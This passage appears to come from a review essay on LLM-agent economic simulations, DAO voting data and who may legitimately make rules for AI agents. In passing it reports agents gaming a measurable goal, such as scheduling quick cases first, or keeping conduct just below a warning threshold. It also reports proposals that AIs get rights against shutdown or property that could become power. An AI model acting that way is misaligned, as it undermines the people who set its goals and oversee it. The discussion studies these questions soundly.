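The Lucas critique, which Karten and colleagues believe elections can soften, dates from 1976. Robert Lucas criticized forecasters who fitted equations to past data, such as the share of each extra dollar that households spent, and used them to predict the effects of a new policy. The fitted numbers reflect choices people made under the old policy, so they may change when the policy does. Suppose households have usually spent 90 cents of each extra dollar because most of their pay rises were permanent. If the government announces a one-year tax cut, they may save most of it, in which case a forecast of their spending based on the 90 cents will be far too high.

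A simulation can therefore match a population's statistics exactly and still get its response to a new policy wrong. Suppose people earn $50,000 on average under a flat income tax of 30 percent, and a planner considers raising the rate to 40 percent. They would then keep 60 cents of each dollar instead of 70. What happens next depends on the elasticity of their income:

| Elasticity | Income at 30% | Income at 40% | Tax per person at 30% | Tax per person at 40% |
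|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| 1 | $50,000 | $42,900 | $15,000 | $17,100 |
| 3 | $50,000 | $31,500 | $15,000 | $12,600 |

All three populations look the same in a survey taken before the tax rate goes up. The higher rate then increases revenue by a third in one population and reduces it by 16 percent in another.

Giving agents realistic backgrounds doesn't show a planner whether they respond to policy as real people would. The LLM Economist took its workers' earning power from US census data, but a language model determined how they responded to tax. *Is AI Widening the Wage Gap?* (2026) similarly uses data on demographics, wages and exposure to AI to set up each agent before the first round. A language model then selects "upgrade", "migrate", "resist" or "exit" for each agent when AI advances or the government steps in. The data therefore describe the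 population before the policy, but the response the planner wants to predict comes from the model.

Language-model agents have an advantage over the equations Lucas criticised because they can read a new rule and change their behaviour. But the planner in the LLM Economist learns only how Llama responds to tax, and the elasticities of the two OpenAI models that DeBacker and Ghenis tested differed more than threefold.

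### What would count as validation?

*Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 studies that used interacting language-model agents to simulate human behaviour. Twenty-two relied mainly on subjective checks, such as whether researchers, paid raters or another language model found the agents believable, and 15 of those relied on such checks entirely. Roughly half of the 35 studies made some objective comparison with outside evidence.

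Even an objective comparison can test the wrong thing. Larooij and Törnberg judge a simulation by whether its output is accurate enough for its purpose. Some researchers simulate social media to find out how a change of algorithm affects users, then check whether the simulated posts read like real ones. Unless the algorithm responds to writing style, they should check how users share posts and react to one another. By the same standard, researchers validating a tax simulation need evidence about how working hours and incomes change when taxes do, even if a simulated nurse talks like a real one.

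Researchers could test whether simulated results carry over to real governance by simulating a past tax reform and comparing the result with what happened. But language models are trained on the scientific literature, so an effect that seems to emerge from a simulation may come from the training data. A reform that took effect after the model's training would be a fairer test, provided the researchers recorded their prediction before seeing the outcome.

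Simulated people may also be too alike. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that most studies measuring variation among simulated agents found less than exists among people. Suppose half of a population would ignore a tax rise and the other half would cut their incomes by 20 percent. A hundred copies of the average person would each cut their income by 10 percent. If everyone started with the same income, the simulated total would be correct, but a planner wouldn't see that half the population reacts strongly, or that an election over the tax might be bitter.

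Results can also depend on details of the set-up. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) reports that the same change to a simulation shifted the result by 76 percentage points with one leading model and by 1 point with another. Repeating runs and slightly varying the set-up would reveal such problems, but *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), an earlier version of Larooij and Törnberg's review, found that most studies relied on a single run. Cost is a weak reason to keep simulations simple, since a run with 100 agents and 100,000 short exchanges would cost about $5 at the cheapest OpenAI prices in the published review.

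### The case for simulating anyway

Simulations can be useful without replacing evidence about people. *Position: LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* accepts that results so far are limited, but argues that researchers can overcome the main problems, for example by giving models more context and training them on social science data. It recommends using simulations now for pilot and exploratory studies. A real tax experiment can take years and harm participants, so a simulation would be useful if it picked out promising tax schedules better than guesswork. The AI Economist used simulation to learn tax schedules, and one of them kept part of its advantage when people played the game.

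Simulations are most useful when they reveal something a planner can check without them. In the AI Economist, for example, agents discovered that they could save tax by shifting income. Arithmetic confirms that this would work for anyone under the same rates, although the simulation doesn't show how many people would bother. A planner can close such a loophole without first deciding whether the agents resemble people, but can't confirm by arithmetic that a tax schedule would raise human welfare by 8 percent.

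Language also lets agents name patterns such as a recession or a tax revolt, argue about them and set up institutions to deal with them, as people do. Older simulations couldn't represent this behaviour. Larooij and Törnberg see the change as a reason for optimism, but they also point out that the best older simulations were simple enough to explain something. Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation doesn't describe any real city accurately, but it is easy to follow how neighbours' preferences produce the pattern. A simulation with a hundred language models is too complicated to explain a result in this way, and so far its predictions aren't accurate enough to make up for that.

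### A town where the money stopped moving

Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, put 100 agents in a simulated version of Lakeside, a tourist district in Pokhara, Nepal. The agents worked shifts, bought food and saved money, and some owned businesses and could set prices and wages. The software tracked every rupee. The researchers compared runs with one tourist every two hours to runs with six tourists an hour, each lasting two simulated weeks. The table gives averages, with money in Nepalese rupees:

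| | Few tourists | Many tourists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tourists' spending | 88,000 | 1,134,000 | 12.9 |
| Business revenue | 289,000 | 1,337,000 | 4.6 |
| Businesses that traded, out of 762 | 304 | 458 | 1.5 |
| Wages paid | 260,000 | 267,000 | 1.03 |
| Share of menu items repriced | 0.27% | 0.32% | – |

Wages and prices hardly changed, and the share of revenue that went to wages fell from 90 to 20 percent. If business revenue includes everything the tourists spent, residents spent almost no more with many tourists (about 203,000 rupees) than with few (about 202,000).

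The agents also held on to money given to them directly. When the researchers gave 5,000 rupees to 20 agents chosen at random, those agents still had almost 97 percent of it 13 days later. Regmi and colleagues estimate that the agents spent 3 to 4 percent, compared with 20 to 50 percent in studies of human households. Thirteen days is a short time to spend a windfall, so this comparison may exaggerate the difference. Still, attracting tourists to this town would not help its workers, and cash payments would make the recipients richer but do little for anyone else.

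The result may reflect the set-up more than AI agents in general. In a typical run, owners used the tool for setting prices only about 18 times out of 28,000 actions. The designers had also made the starting prices slow to change, and they haven't worked out how much each factor contributed. They suggest reminding owners that they can raise wages when a shift sells out, but they haven't tried it. If one sentence in a prompt made wages change, we could learn little from the town about economies whose agents have different prompts.

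The simulated economy changed substantially when Regmi and colleagues replaced Qwen3.8-27B with gpt-oss-20b. Median wealth fell by 23 percent, and the share of agents that moved to a different fifth of the wealth ranking rose by 62 percent. Failed economic actions more than doubled, so part of the difference may come from errors in using tools rather than from different choices about saving or giving. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economy, but six matched runs may be too few to detect a moderate effect.

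The results also depended on how long the simulation ran. After two weeks, the correlation between agents' starting and final wealth ranks was 0.96, which suggests that agents rarely move up or down. It fell to 0.83 after 12 weeks and 0.75 after 26, though only one run lasted 26 weeks. A planner that stopped the simulation after two weeks might introduce a wealth tax to fix a problem that was already easing.

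### What a test population leaves out

The simulated town had no government and a fixed population. Workers in the LLM Economist could cut their hours but could not leave. Real operators can move their agents elsewhere. An operator that earns $10 a day in a marketplace with a 20 percent tax keeps $8, so it would gain by moving to an untaxed marketplace where it could earn $8.50. If the highest earners leave first, the planner loses the agents whose taxes funded the redistribution. An equal payment to every agent also attracts newcomers that join only to collect it.

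Operators can also retrain or replace their agents when a rule changes, so the Lucas critique applies to deployed agents as well as to people. In the simulated Cournot market, the same three models faced the sanctions in every run. In a real market, an operator that kept paying fines would change the prompt or the model until the fines stopped. A test with fixed models can't show whether the new agent would stop dividing the market or just keep its specialisation below the level that triggers a warning.

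Simulations also avoid disputes about facts. The software in the Lakeside town had a complete record of who paid whom. In a real market, a seller may say it delivered a usable dataset while the buyer says the files were worthless. Somebody then has to examine the evidence and will sometimes make the wrong decision.

Few experiments count the cost of enforcing a rule. Suppose a marketplace handles 1,000 sales a day, and without audits 50 of them would be dishonest and do $20 of harm each, or $1,000 in total. Auditing one sale in five stops the cheating. If an audit costs $4, the marketplace spends $800 a day and the rule is worth having. If it costs $6, the marketplace spends $1,200 to prevent $1,000 of harm. In a simulation with free audits, the rule would look worthwhile whether real audits cost $4 or $6.

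### Votes that control real funds

Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) provide evidence from outside the laboratory. A DAO holds funds on a blockchain, its members vote on how to use them, and smart contracts can carry out the decisions. Members usually have one vote per token and can buy more tokens. *Centralized Governance in Decentralized Organizations* (Cong, Rabetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 10,000 DAOs were active in early 2025, with about $22.5 billion in their treasuries. Because the voters in these studies are people and firms, the results are evidence about the rules but not about how AI agents would behave under them.

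Cong and colleagues found that turnout in decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) averaged about 6.3 percent, compared with 70 to 80 percent in votes at traditional companies. The top tenth of voters had 76.2 percent of the voting power used, a share that excludes tokens whose holders didn't vote. If the turnout figure counts members, a typical DAO with 10,000 members would have about 630 voters, and 63 of them would cast about three-quarters of the votes.

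Other studies measure turnout differently but also find that it is very low. *Blockchain Governance* (2024) reports that on four platforms about 5 percent of tokens were used in a given vote, and that the three or four largest voters usually made up a majority. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) cites a turnout of 1 to 2 percent of eligible voters in the latest votes that researchers had analysed.

Real money also attracts people who want to profit from the vote. Cong and colleagues found that people who managed proposals earned 9.5 percent more, after adjusting for the market, on trades made before a proposal appeared than on trades made shortly afterwards. In April 2022 an attacker used flash loans, which a borrower takes out and repays within a single transaction, to gain enough votes in a project called Beanstalk to pass two proposals. The proposals drained about $181 million from its treasury.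 In another DAO, Compound, a large token holder known as Humpy pushed through a proposal to send $24 million in tokens to a project Humpy controlled. Each agent in Emergence World had one vote and couldn't borrow more, so this weakness could not have appeared in those towns.

### How good is an AI voter that agrees with the result?

AI agents might vote for people who don't vote because reading proposals takes too long. *DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent based on GPT-4o-mini on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs, including Uniswap and Aave. The agent read each proposal, the forum discussion, the running vote, and information about similar proposals and market prices. It chose the option it judged best for the organisation's long-term growth. Its choice matched the result 92.5 percent of the time, compared with 76.6 percent for the average human voter who had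 taken part in at least five votes. Without the discussion or the running vote, it still matched 91.7 percent of results.

A rule that always voted yes would also have scored well, because DAOs approve most proposals. Capponi and colleagues don't report how well it would have done, but they do divide the proposals by whether they involved a change:

| Type of vote | Number | Human agreement with result | AI agreement with result |
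|---|---|---|---|
| Two options, change | 2,553 | 94.3% | 99.1% |
| Two options, no change | 398 | 61.2% | 63.7% |
| Several options, change | 360 | 83.3% | 89.1% |
| Several options, no change | 71 | 42.1% | 35.7% |

The paper says "change" means that the proposal called for one, but elsewhere uses the label for the direction of the decision. If it means that the DAO decided to make the change, a voter that always said yes would have been right in 2,553 of the 2,951 two-option votes, or 87 percent, compared with 94 percent for the AI agent. If it means only that somebody proposed a change, the table can't be used to calculate how often that voter would have been right.

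Approval rates in other DAOs fall in a similar range. *On Fairness Concerns in the Blockchain Ecosystem* (2024) counts 101 executed and 15 defeated proposals at Compound up to November 2022, so always voting yes would have matched 87 percent of those results. *Democracy for DAOs* (2025) reports an average approval rate of 96.8 percent in a group of DAOs on another blockchain, the Internet Computer. If the eight DAOs in the DAO-AI study were similar, the agent's 92.5 percent was mostly due to voters approving nearly every proposal.

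Close votes are a harder test, and an extra voter is most likely to matter in them. In the 156 cases where the winning option had no more than 60 percent of the voting power, the agent matched the result 54 percent of the time. It matched 58 percent of the close votes with two options, not much better than tossing a coin. Its training data may also have included information about some of the older votes.

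Agreeing with a vote's result doesn't show that the agent chose well, since a few large token holders often decide the result. Capponi and colleagues therefore checked how markets reacted. In two-option votes, the price of a DAO's token rose after 46 to 52 percent of the agent's choices and 46 to 48 percent of the DAOs' own decisions. These figures give little reason to think the agent's judgement was better than the voters', or that either was good.

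The agent also could not influence the votes it studied, because they were already over. If thousands of members let it vote for them, people would start writing proposals to win its approval, and its record on older proposals would no longer reliably show how well it votes. A high rate of agreement can also hide a disastrous mistake. Suppose a DAO votes on 999 routine proposals that each earn it $10,000, and on one that looks routine but would drain $20 million from its treasury. A voter that always says yes is right 99.9 percent of the time, but if its vote decides the result, the DAO loses about $10 million overall.

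## Who has the right to make rules for AI agents, and can agents share it?

A rule can work well even if whoever imposed it had no right to do so. The owner of the shared cluster has the right to charge $16 for a heavy job if the five companies accepted its terms when they joined. If a stranger broke into the billing system and imposed the same charge, the agents would respond the same way and the total value would be just as high, but the companies would have no duty to pay.

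Strategy-proofness doesn't settle who may take part. When all five agents report their favourite caps on heavy computing, the middle report is 6 hours. If the planner counts only the agents that favour 6, 8 and 10 hours, the middle report is 8. None of the three can gain by misreporting, so the rule is still strategy-proof, but it ignores two companies that are bound by the cap.

### Participation and results

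In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (1998), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf bases legitimacy on arguments that give people a moral duty to obey a decision even when they would have preferred another. Arguments for what he calls input legitimacy hold that people should obey because the decision expresses their own preferences, through their participation. Arguments for output legitimacy hold that they should obey because the decision serves their common interest and solves problems they couldn't solve separately. His *Legitimationskonzepte jenseits des Nationalstaats* (2004) adds that governing needs such a justification when it overrides the preferences or interests of those it affects. A planner that charges other companies for running heavy jobs therefore needs a justification, while a company that just chooses to run lean jobs itself does not.

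The charge on the cluster is well justified by its results, since it can raise the total from $50 a day to $100. Whether it is also justified by participation depends on how the owner introduced it. Unanimous consent would give the strongest justification of this kind, because nobody can complain about a rule they accepted, but it would let a single company block any charge. Majority voting avoids that deadlock but needs more justification than people often assume. Scharpf argues that a majority can bind a minority only if it gives some weight to the minority's welfare, and an agent instructed to maximise its operator's profit gives that welfare no weight. In the LLM Economist, two workers kept electing each other while following the voting procedure correctly, and the third still did worst.

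Good results therefore include limits on what a majority may do, such as individual rights and independent courts. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) adds a category called "throughput", which covers how accountable, transparent, efficient and open to consultation the governing process is. The owner of the cluster could publish its estimate of the harm from a heavy job and let companies challenge the figure. This might expose a mistake, but it would not give a say in the charge, or a benefit from it, to a company that had neither.

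*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that people regard power as rightful when the rules come from sources they see as representing them, and that good performance alone isn't enough. It recommends making AI rules in institutions that a community already recognises, with published reasons, scheduled revisions and a right to petition for changes and get a reply. This argument is about what people accept, and they can accept an unjust rule or reject a fair one, so acceptance is only evidence of legitimacy.

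A company that hosts AI agents sets the rules for most of them today. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) includes such rules in its definition of an agent society and compares them to a social contract, in which members accept shared constraints in order to live together. The comparison is weak for the agents, because putting a platform's rules into an agent's prompt isn't the same as asking for its consent. The agent's operator did consent when signing up, and that consent means more if the operator could have chosen another platform.

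### People set the ends and agents choose the means

Törnberg would have people decide an agent population's purposes and the risks it may take, while the agents decide how to do the work. Under the principle of human direction, a research funder might choose a disease and pay for independently validated progress, while agents pick the hypotheses and methods. The principle of accountable and contestable authority applies to anyone who enforces rules, including an agent that edits a journal. The editor's decisions and reasons go on record, an independent body hears appeals, and the editor keeps its position only as long as its performance justifies it.

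Törnberg also wants designers to run matched populations of agents under different rules and learn from the results. Such experiments can show whether agents keep to an objective, but not whether the objective is legitimate. Researchers might find that agents make 95 percent of a city's deliveries on time under one rule and only 80 percent under another, without learning whether the city should allow deliveries at night.

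There are good reasons for people to set the purposes, since they bear the consequences and courts and voters can hold them responsible. Agents are harder to hold responsible because an operator can copy, replace or reconfigure them overnight. Leaving other decisions to agents also spares people from approving every action. Törnberg draws on Ostrom's distinction between constitutional rules, which settle who has authority, and the rules for making collective decisions and for everyday conduct. People can keep control of the constitutional rules and delegate much of the rest.

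But the way agents pursue a goal also affects people. Suppose a health service tells its agents to cut the average waiting time by a fifth. They could do this by scheduling quick cases first, so that patients with complicated conditions wait longer. The agents would then have decided who waits, even though the goal hadn't changed. Törnberg acknowledges that measurable goals encourage narrow optimisation and calls for ways to revise them, which helps once somebody has noticed the problem.

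Human control isn't automatically legitimate, either. Törnberg requires that the people in charge answer to those affected, so a company's board can't claim the right to set an agent's goals just because its members are human. MoltJournal, a journal for research agents that Törnberg runs, ties every agent to an operator and keeps a public log of decisions. It applies five of the seven principles, on matters such as reviewing, editorial authority and correction. The five don't include human direction, so the journal doesn't yet show how affected people would set agents' aims.

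People can also lose authority in practice while formally keeping it. Reid and colleagues describe how each transfer of judgement to an agent can look reasonable and remain well controlled, while together the transfers leave people with little influence. Fully automated arrangements tend to outcompete those that need human approval because they are faster. A committee that has to approve 500 plans in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each, while a competitor without a committee doesn't have to wait for approval.

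### Agents legislate and their owners answer for them

In AgentCity, agents write the laws for their joint projects within a constitution that people control. Ruan and Zhang argue that this can serve society as well as the owners:

1. Every agent, and everything it creates, traces back to a human owner.
2. Rewards and penalties reach that owner, who therefore has a reason to keep the agent in line.
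3. If most owners are reasonable, agents that are each aligned with their owners will together act as human society intends, without rules imposed from above.

Much of this is attractive because nobody has to control all the agents or understand their reasoning, operators get a say that a platform might deny them, and the victim of a misbehaving agent can pursue a person who has legal standing. The weak point is the last step, from owners to society.

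Suppose three firms run delivery agents in a city. The large firm has 60 agents and the two small ones have 25 and 15. The agents vote on a law to allow deliveries at night, which would have these effects each night:

| Group | Effect on each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Large firm | +$1,100 | +$1,100 |
| 2 small firms | −$100 | −$200 |
| 2,000 customers | +$0.25 | +$500 |
| 500 residents kept awake | −$4 | −$2,000 |
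| Everyone | | −$600 |

AgentCity gives each agent one vote. If all the agents vote as their owners wish, the law passes by 60 votes to 40. Nobody has broken a rule, so there is nothing to penalise, but the city is $600 worse off each night, and the residents, who own no agents, bear most of the loss.

On the compute cluster, faithful agents also produced a bad result, but the companies they harmed were members and could vote for a charge. The residents can't vote for one, because AgentCity enrols only funders, who provide capital and set the system's mandate, and owners, who provide agents and deposits. Scharpf describes the same problem between countries. German voters could legitimise their central bank's interest rates, but those rates could also cause job losses in France, where people had not chosen them.

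Ruan and Zhang could reply that reasonable owners would consider the residents. But then the residents would be relying on the owners' goodwill, not on the owners being accountable, and the large firm would have to give up $1,100 a night voluntarily. The funders could instead write a noise limit into the constitution. That would work, but the rule would be imposed from above, by funders who might not live in the city either. The human panel that judges disputes can also amend the constitution. Its members aren't allowed to have links to participating agents, which excludes the firms but doesn't give the residents a seat.

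The best reply is that the residents could sue. AgentCity's record of ownership would help them find the right firm, and if they could recover their full $2,000 a night, the large firm would lose $900 by delivering and would stop. Ordinary law would then protect them, with AgentCity supplying the evidence. But if 40 firms each added a little noise, perhaps none would have caused enough harm to be liable. Reid and colleagues exclude this kind of harm from their framework for managing agents because no single failure causes it.

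A designer could close part of the gap by letting people without agents bring complaints to the panel and claim compensation from owners' deposits. Forfeited deposits currently go to AgentCity's treasury, which spends them on insurance, transaction costs and rewards for taking part in governance.

### Rights for the agents themselves

Törnberg treats agents as acting for people, as do Ruan and Zhang. If agents had interests of their own, people might owe them something as well. Salib and Goldstein argue for giving advanced AIs contract and property rights to protect human safety, and they don't assume that AIs are conscious. They point out that corporations already have such rights. A court could enforce a limited bargain, such as a person giving an AI computing time for its own goals in return for a cure for a disease, but it couldn't enforce a promise between people and AIs not to destroy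 each other, because nobody would be left to sue. Property also gives an AI something to lose, so fines could deter it from fraud or violence.

Other scholars, who worry that AIs may soon be able to suffer, have proposed protective rights, such as a right not to be shut down arbitrarily. Salib and Goldstein doubt that these would prevent conflict. They argue that people can't credibly promise to honour such a right as AIs grow more powerful, and that it benefits AIs at a roughly equal loss to people. Trade benefits both sides, so both have a reason to continue it. They conclude that even people who care mainly about AI suffering should support contract rights first. That may not hold for every AI that can suffer, since an AI with nothing to sell would gain little from the right to make contracts.

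Critics worry that AIs would use the wealth from their contracts to gain power over people. Salib and Goldstein answer that the rights, wherever they make any difference, should on balance make peace more likely. Their answer depends on trade remaining worthwhile for the AIs, which *If Anyone Builds It* disputes.

Legal personhood could also protect operators at the expense of victims. *Positive Alignment* (2026) contrasts making developers or owners strictly liable for what an agent does with letting the agent hold resources and meet its own obligations. Suppose an agent causes $10,000 of damage and owns $100. The victim can claim the full $10,000 if the owner is liable, but gets only $100 if the agent alone is liable. Operators would then have a reason to give their agents few assets. Requiring insurance or keeping the owner liable as well would reduce this problem.

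Owner liability doesn't work when an agent has no owner. Reid and colleagues note that an agent may outlive its owner, or that someone may set it up to act on its own behalf. The agent's own assets may then be all that a victim can claim.

None of this gives agents a right to make rules. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) distinguishes among agents that are subject to law, use it, produce it or enforce it. Salib and Goldstein want AIs to use the law and, in time, to have duties under it, but call political rights for AIs "probably superfluous". Even an AI whose interests count morally wouldn't automatically be entitled to vote, just as societies protect children's interests without letting children vote.

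Owning property can still give an agent political power. In most decentralised autonomous organisations, members can get votes by buying tokens, so an agent that can own tokens could vote there even if nobody had decided that agents should have political rights.

### Whose interests does an agent's vote count?

An agent that votes usually does so for somebody else, and that person may not have chosen it. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) considers buildings where agents negotiate over shared systems such as heating. An agent the tenant never commissioned may bargain with the landlord's agent on the tenant's behalf. If the landlord chose and configured both agents, their agreement is poor evidence that the tenant agrees. The paper therefore treats ways to consent, object and leave as part of the constitution. A guaranteed minimum temperature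 would protect tenants, but somebody has to choose it. Likewise, the paper argues that operators of any software that can block an agent's actions should publish its error rates, log its decisions and let people challenge them.

The vote may also reflect the company behind the model more than the person the agent represents. If a thousand people tell their agents only to "vote sensibly", the model's defaults decide most of the votes. *Toward Web 4.0* warns that a few model operators could come to determine a community's decisions this way. It suggests capping AI agents' share of voting power. If people cast 80 votes and the cap is 20 percent, 400 agents together count for 20 votes, or 0.05 each. The cap protects the influence of people who vote for themselves, but it doesn't make the agents' votes more representative.

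The vote on night deliveries shows how much depends on what the planner counts:

| Who gets a vote | For | Against | Night deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent | 60 | 40 | Allowed |
| Each operator | 1 | 2 | Banned |
| Each resident | 0 | 500 | Banned |
| Each resident and customer | 2,000 | 500 | Allowed |

One vote per agent is the hardest rule to defend. The large firm wins because it divides its work among more agents, and it could gain more votes by dividing the work again, even without hiding that it owns the agents. AgentCity already records every agent's owner, so it could give each owner one vote instead.

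One vote per operator removes that advantage and suits decisions that affect only the operators, such as how to share the cost of a cluster. This rule protects the residents here only because the small firms want to stop a competitor. If night deliveries were profitable for all three firms, they would all vote for them.

One vote per affected person comes closest to Scharpf's idea that those who live under a decision should be its authors, but somebody must first decide who is affected, and counting customers reverses the result. A vote can't settle who is affected, because the planner would have to know who may vote on that question too. In the last row, a rule that costs the city $600 a night can also pass, because a customer who gains 25 cents has as much say as a resident who loses $4.

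### An equal budget for every user

Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every user the same amount of a special currency, which their agents spend on shared resources such as computing power, datasets and priority slots. Users can show how much they care about a resource by how much they spend on it. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who used an imaginary auction among people with equal means to define a fair distribution. The result should pass an envy test, meaning that no user would prefer another user's purchases and unspent money to their own.

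Suppose two users have 100 credits each. One mainly wants a slot on a fast machine and gets it for 60 credits, leaving 40. The other mainly wants a dataset and gets it for 50, leaving 50. The division passes the test if neither user would rather have the other's purchase and remaining credits. But if the first user's agent bids badly and pays 95 credits for the slot, that user has only 5 left and may well envy the other.

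Equal budgets don't fully make up for unequal agents, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. A better agent may bid more cleverly or do more with what it wins. People who have no agent, or don't want one in the market, need another way to be heard. Budgets also stay equal only if rich users can't buy more credits. Tomašev and colleagues consider allowing exchange with ordinary money, but say regulation would have to keep it from defeating the currency's purpose.

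Equality can also reduce total welfare, a loss that economists call the price of fairness. Suppose a hospital and a hobbyist have 100 credits each, and the hospital urgently needs three slots. If the hospital splits its credits evenly, it can bid about 33 for each slot, so the hobbyist, who wants to render a holiday video, can outbid it for one.

Equal budgets would favour the residents in the case of night deliveries. If each resident spent 40 credits and each customer 2.5, in proportion to what they stand to lose or gain, the residents would bid 20,000 credits against the customers' 5,000. The large firm could add only its own 100. But residents share a quiet street, unlike a slot on a machine, so a resident who bids nothing sleeps just as well if the neighbours bid enough. Many might leave the bidding to others, and the residents could lose despite caring more.

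### Which community may authorise an agent?

In Resourced Authority, people spend a special currency to start or stop an agent. Chandra and colleagues list "community standing to authorize" among the conditions for using it. A community can be clearly defined and still lack this standing. For example, the shareholders of the large delivery firm have no standing to decide how much noise the residents must accept.

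Chandra and colleagues write that their mechanism takes as given whose preferences count, and they don't give a test for who has standing. When they rate possible uses, they score agents on five conditions, including whether the community is bounded, but standing is not one of them.

The proposed ways of adopting the system suggest different sources of authority. A regulator could require it for certain agents, and the community's authority would then come from law. Members of a cooperative could adopt it for an agent they own together, with their consent justifying its use among themselves. A laboratory could use a simplified version as an internal check, relying on its authority over its own systems. Membership and ownership give no authority over outsiders, so a cooperative whose agent keeps a neighbouring district awake would still need either a legal right to do so or the neighbours'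 agreement.

Requiring a minimum level of support for an agent makes it harder for a small group to take control, but Chandra and colleagues accept that meeting the minimum doesn't prove legitimacy. If the minimum is 100, five people who give 4 units each could meet it in a city of 100,000 where nobody else takes part. Low turnout is a realistic worry because few members vote in decentralised autonomous organisations.

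Residents who don't vote also lose their claim to the company's bond, which compensates only people who opposed the agent. A resident who didn't know about the vote, or had already spent their currency on something else, gets nothing, however much the agent harmed them.

A community with the right to make a decision still needs someone to carry it out. Chandra and colleagues treat whoever holds the key that signs the agent's compute licence as the real governing authority. They suggest dividing the key among representatives of the people affected, or giving it to a regulator or an independent custodian. If the company that deploys the agent held the key alone, it could renew the licence even after the community had voted to stop the agent.
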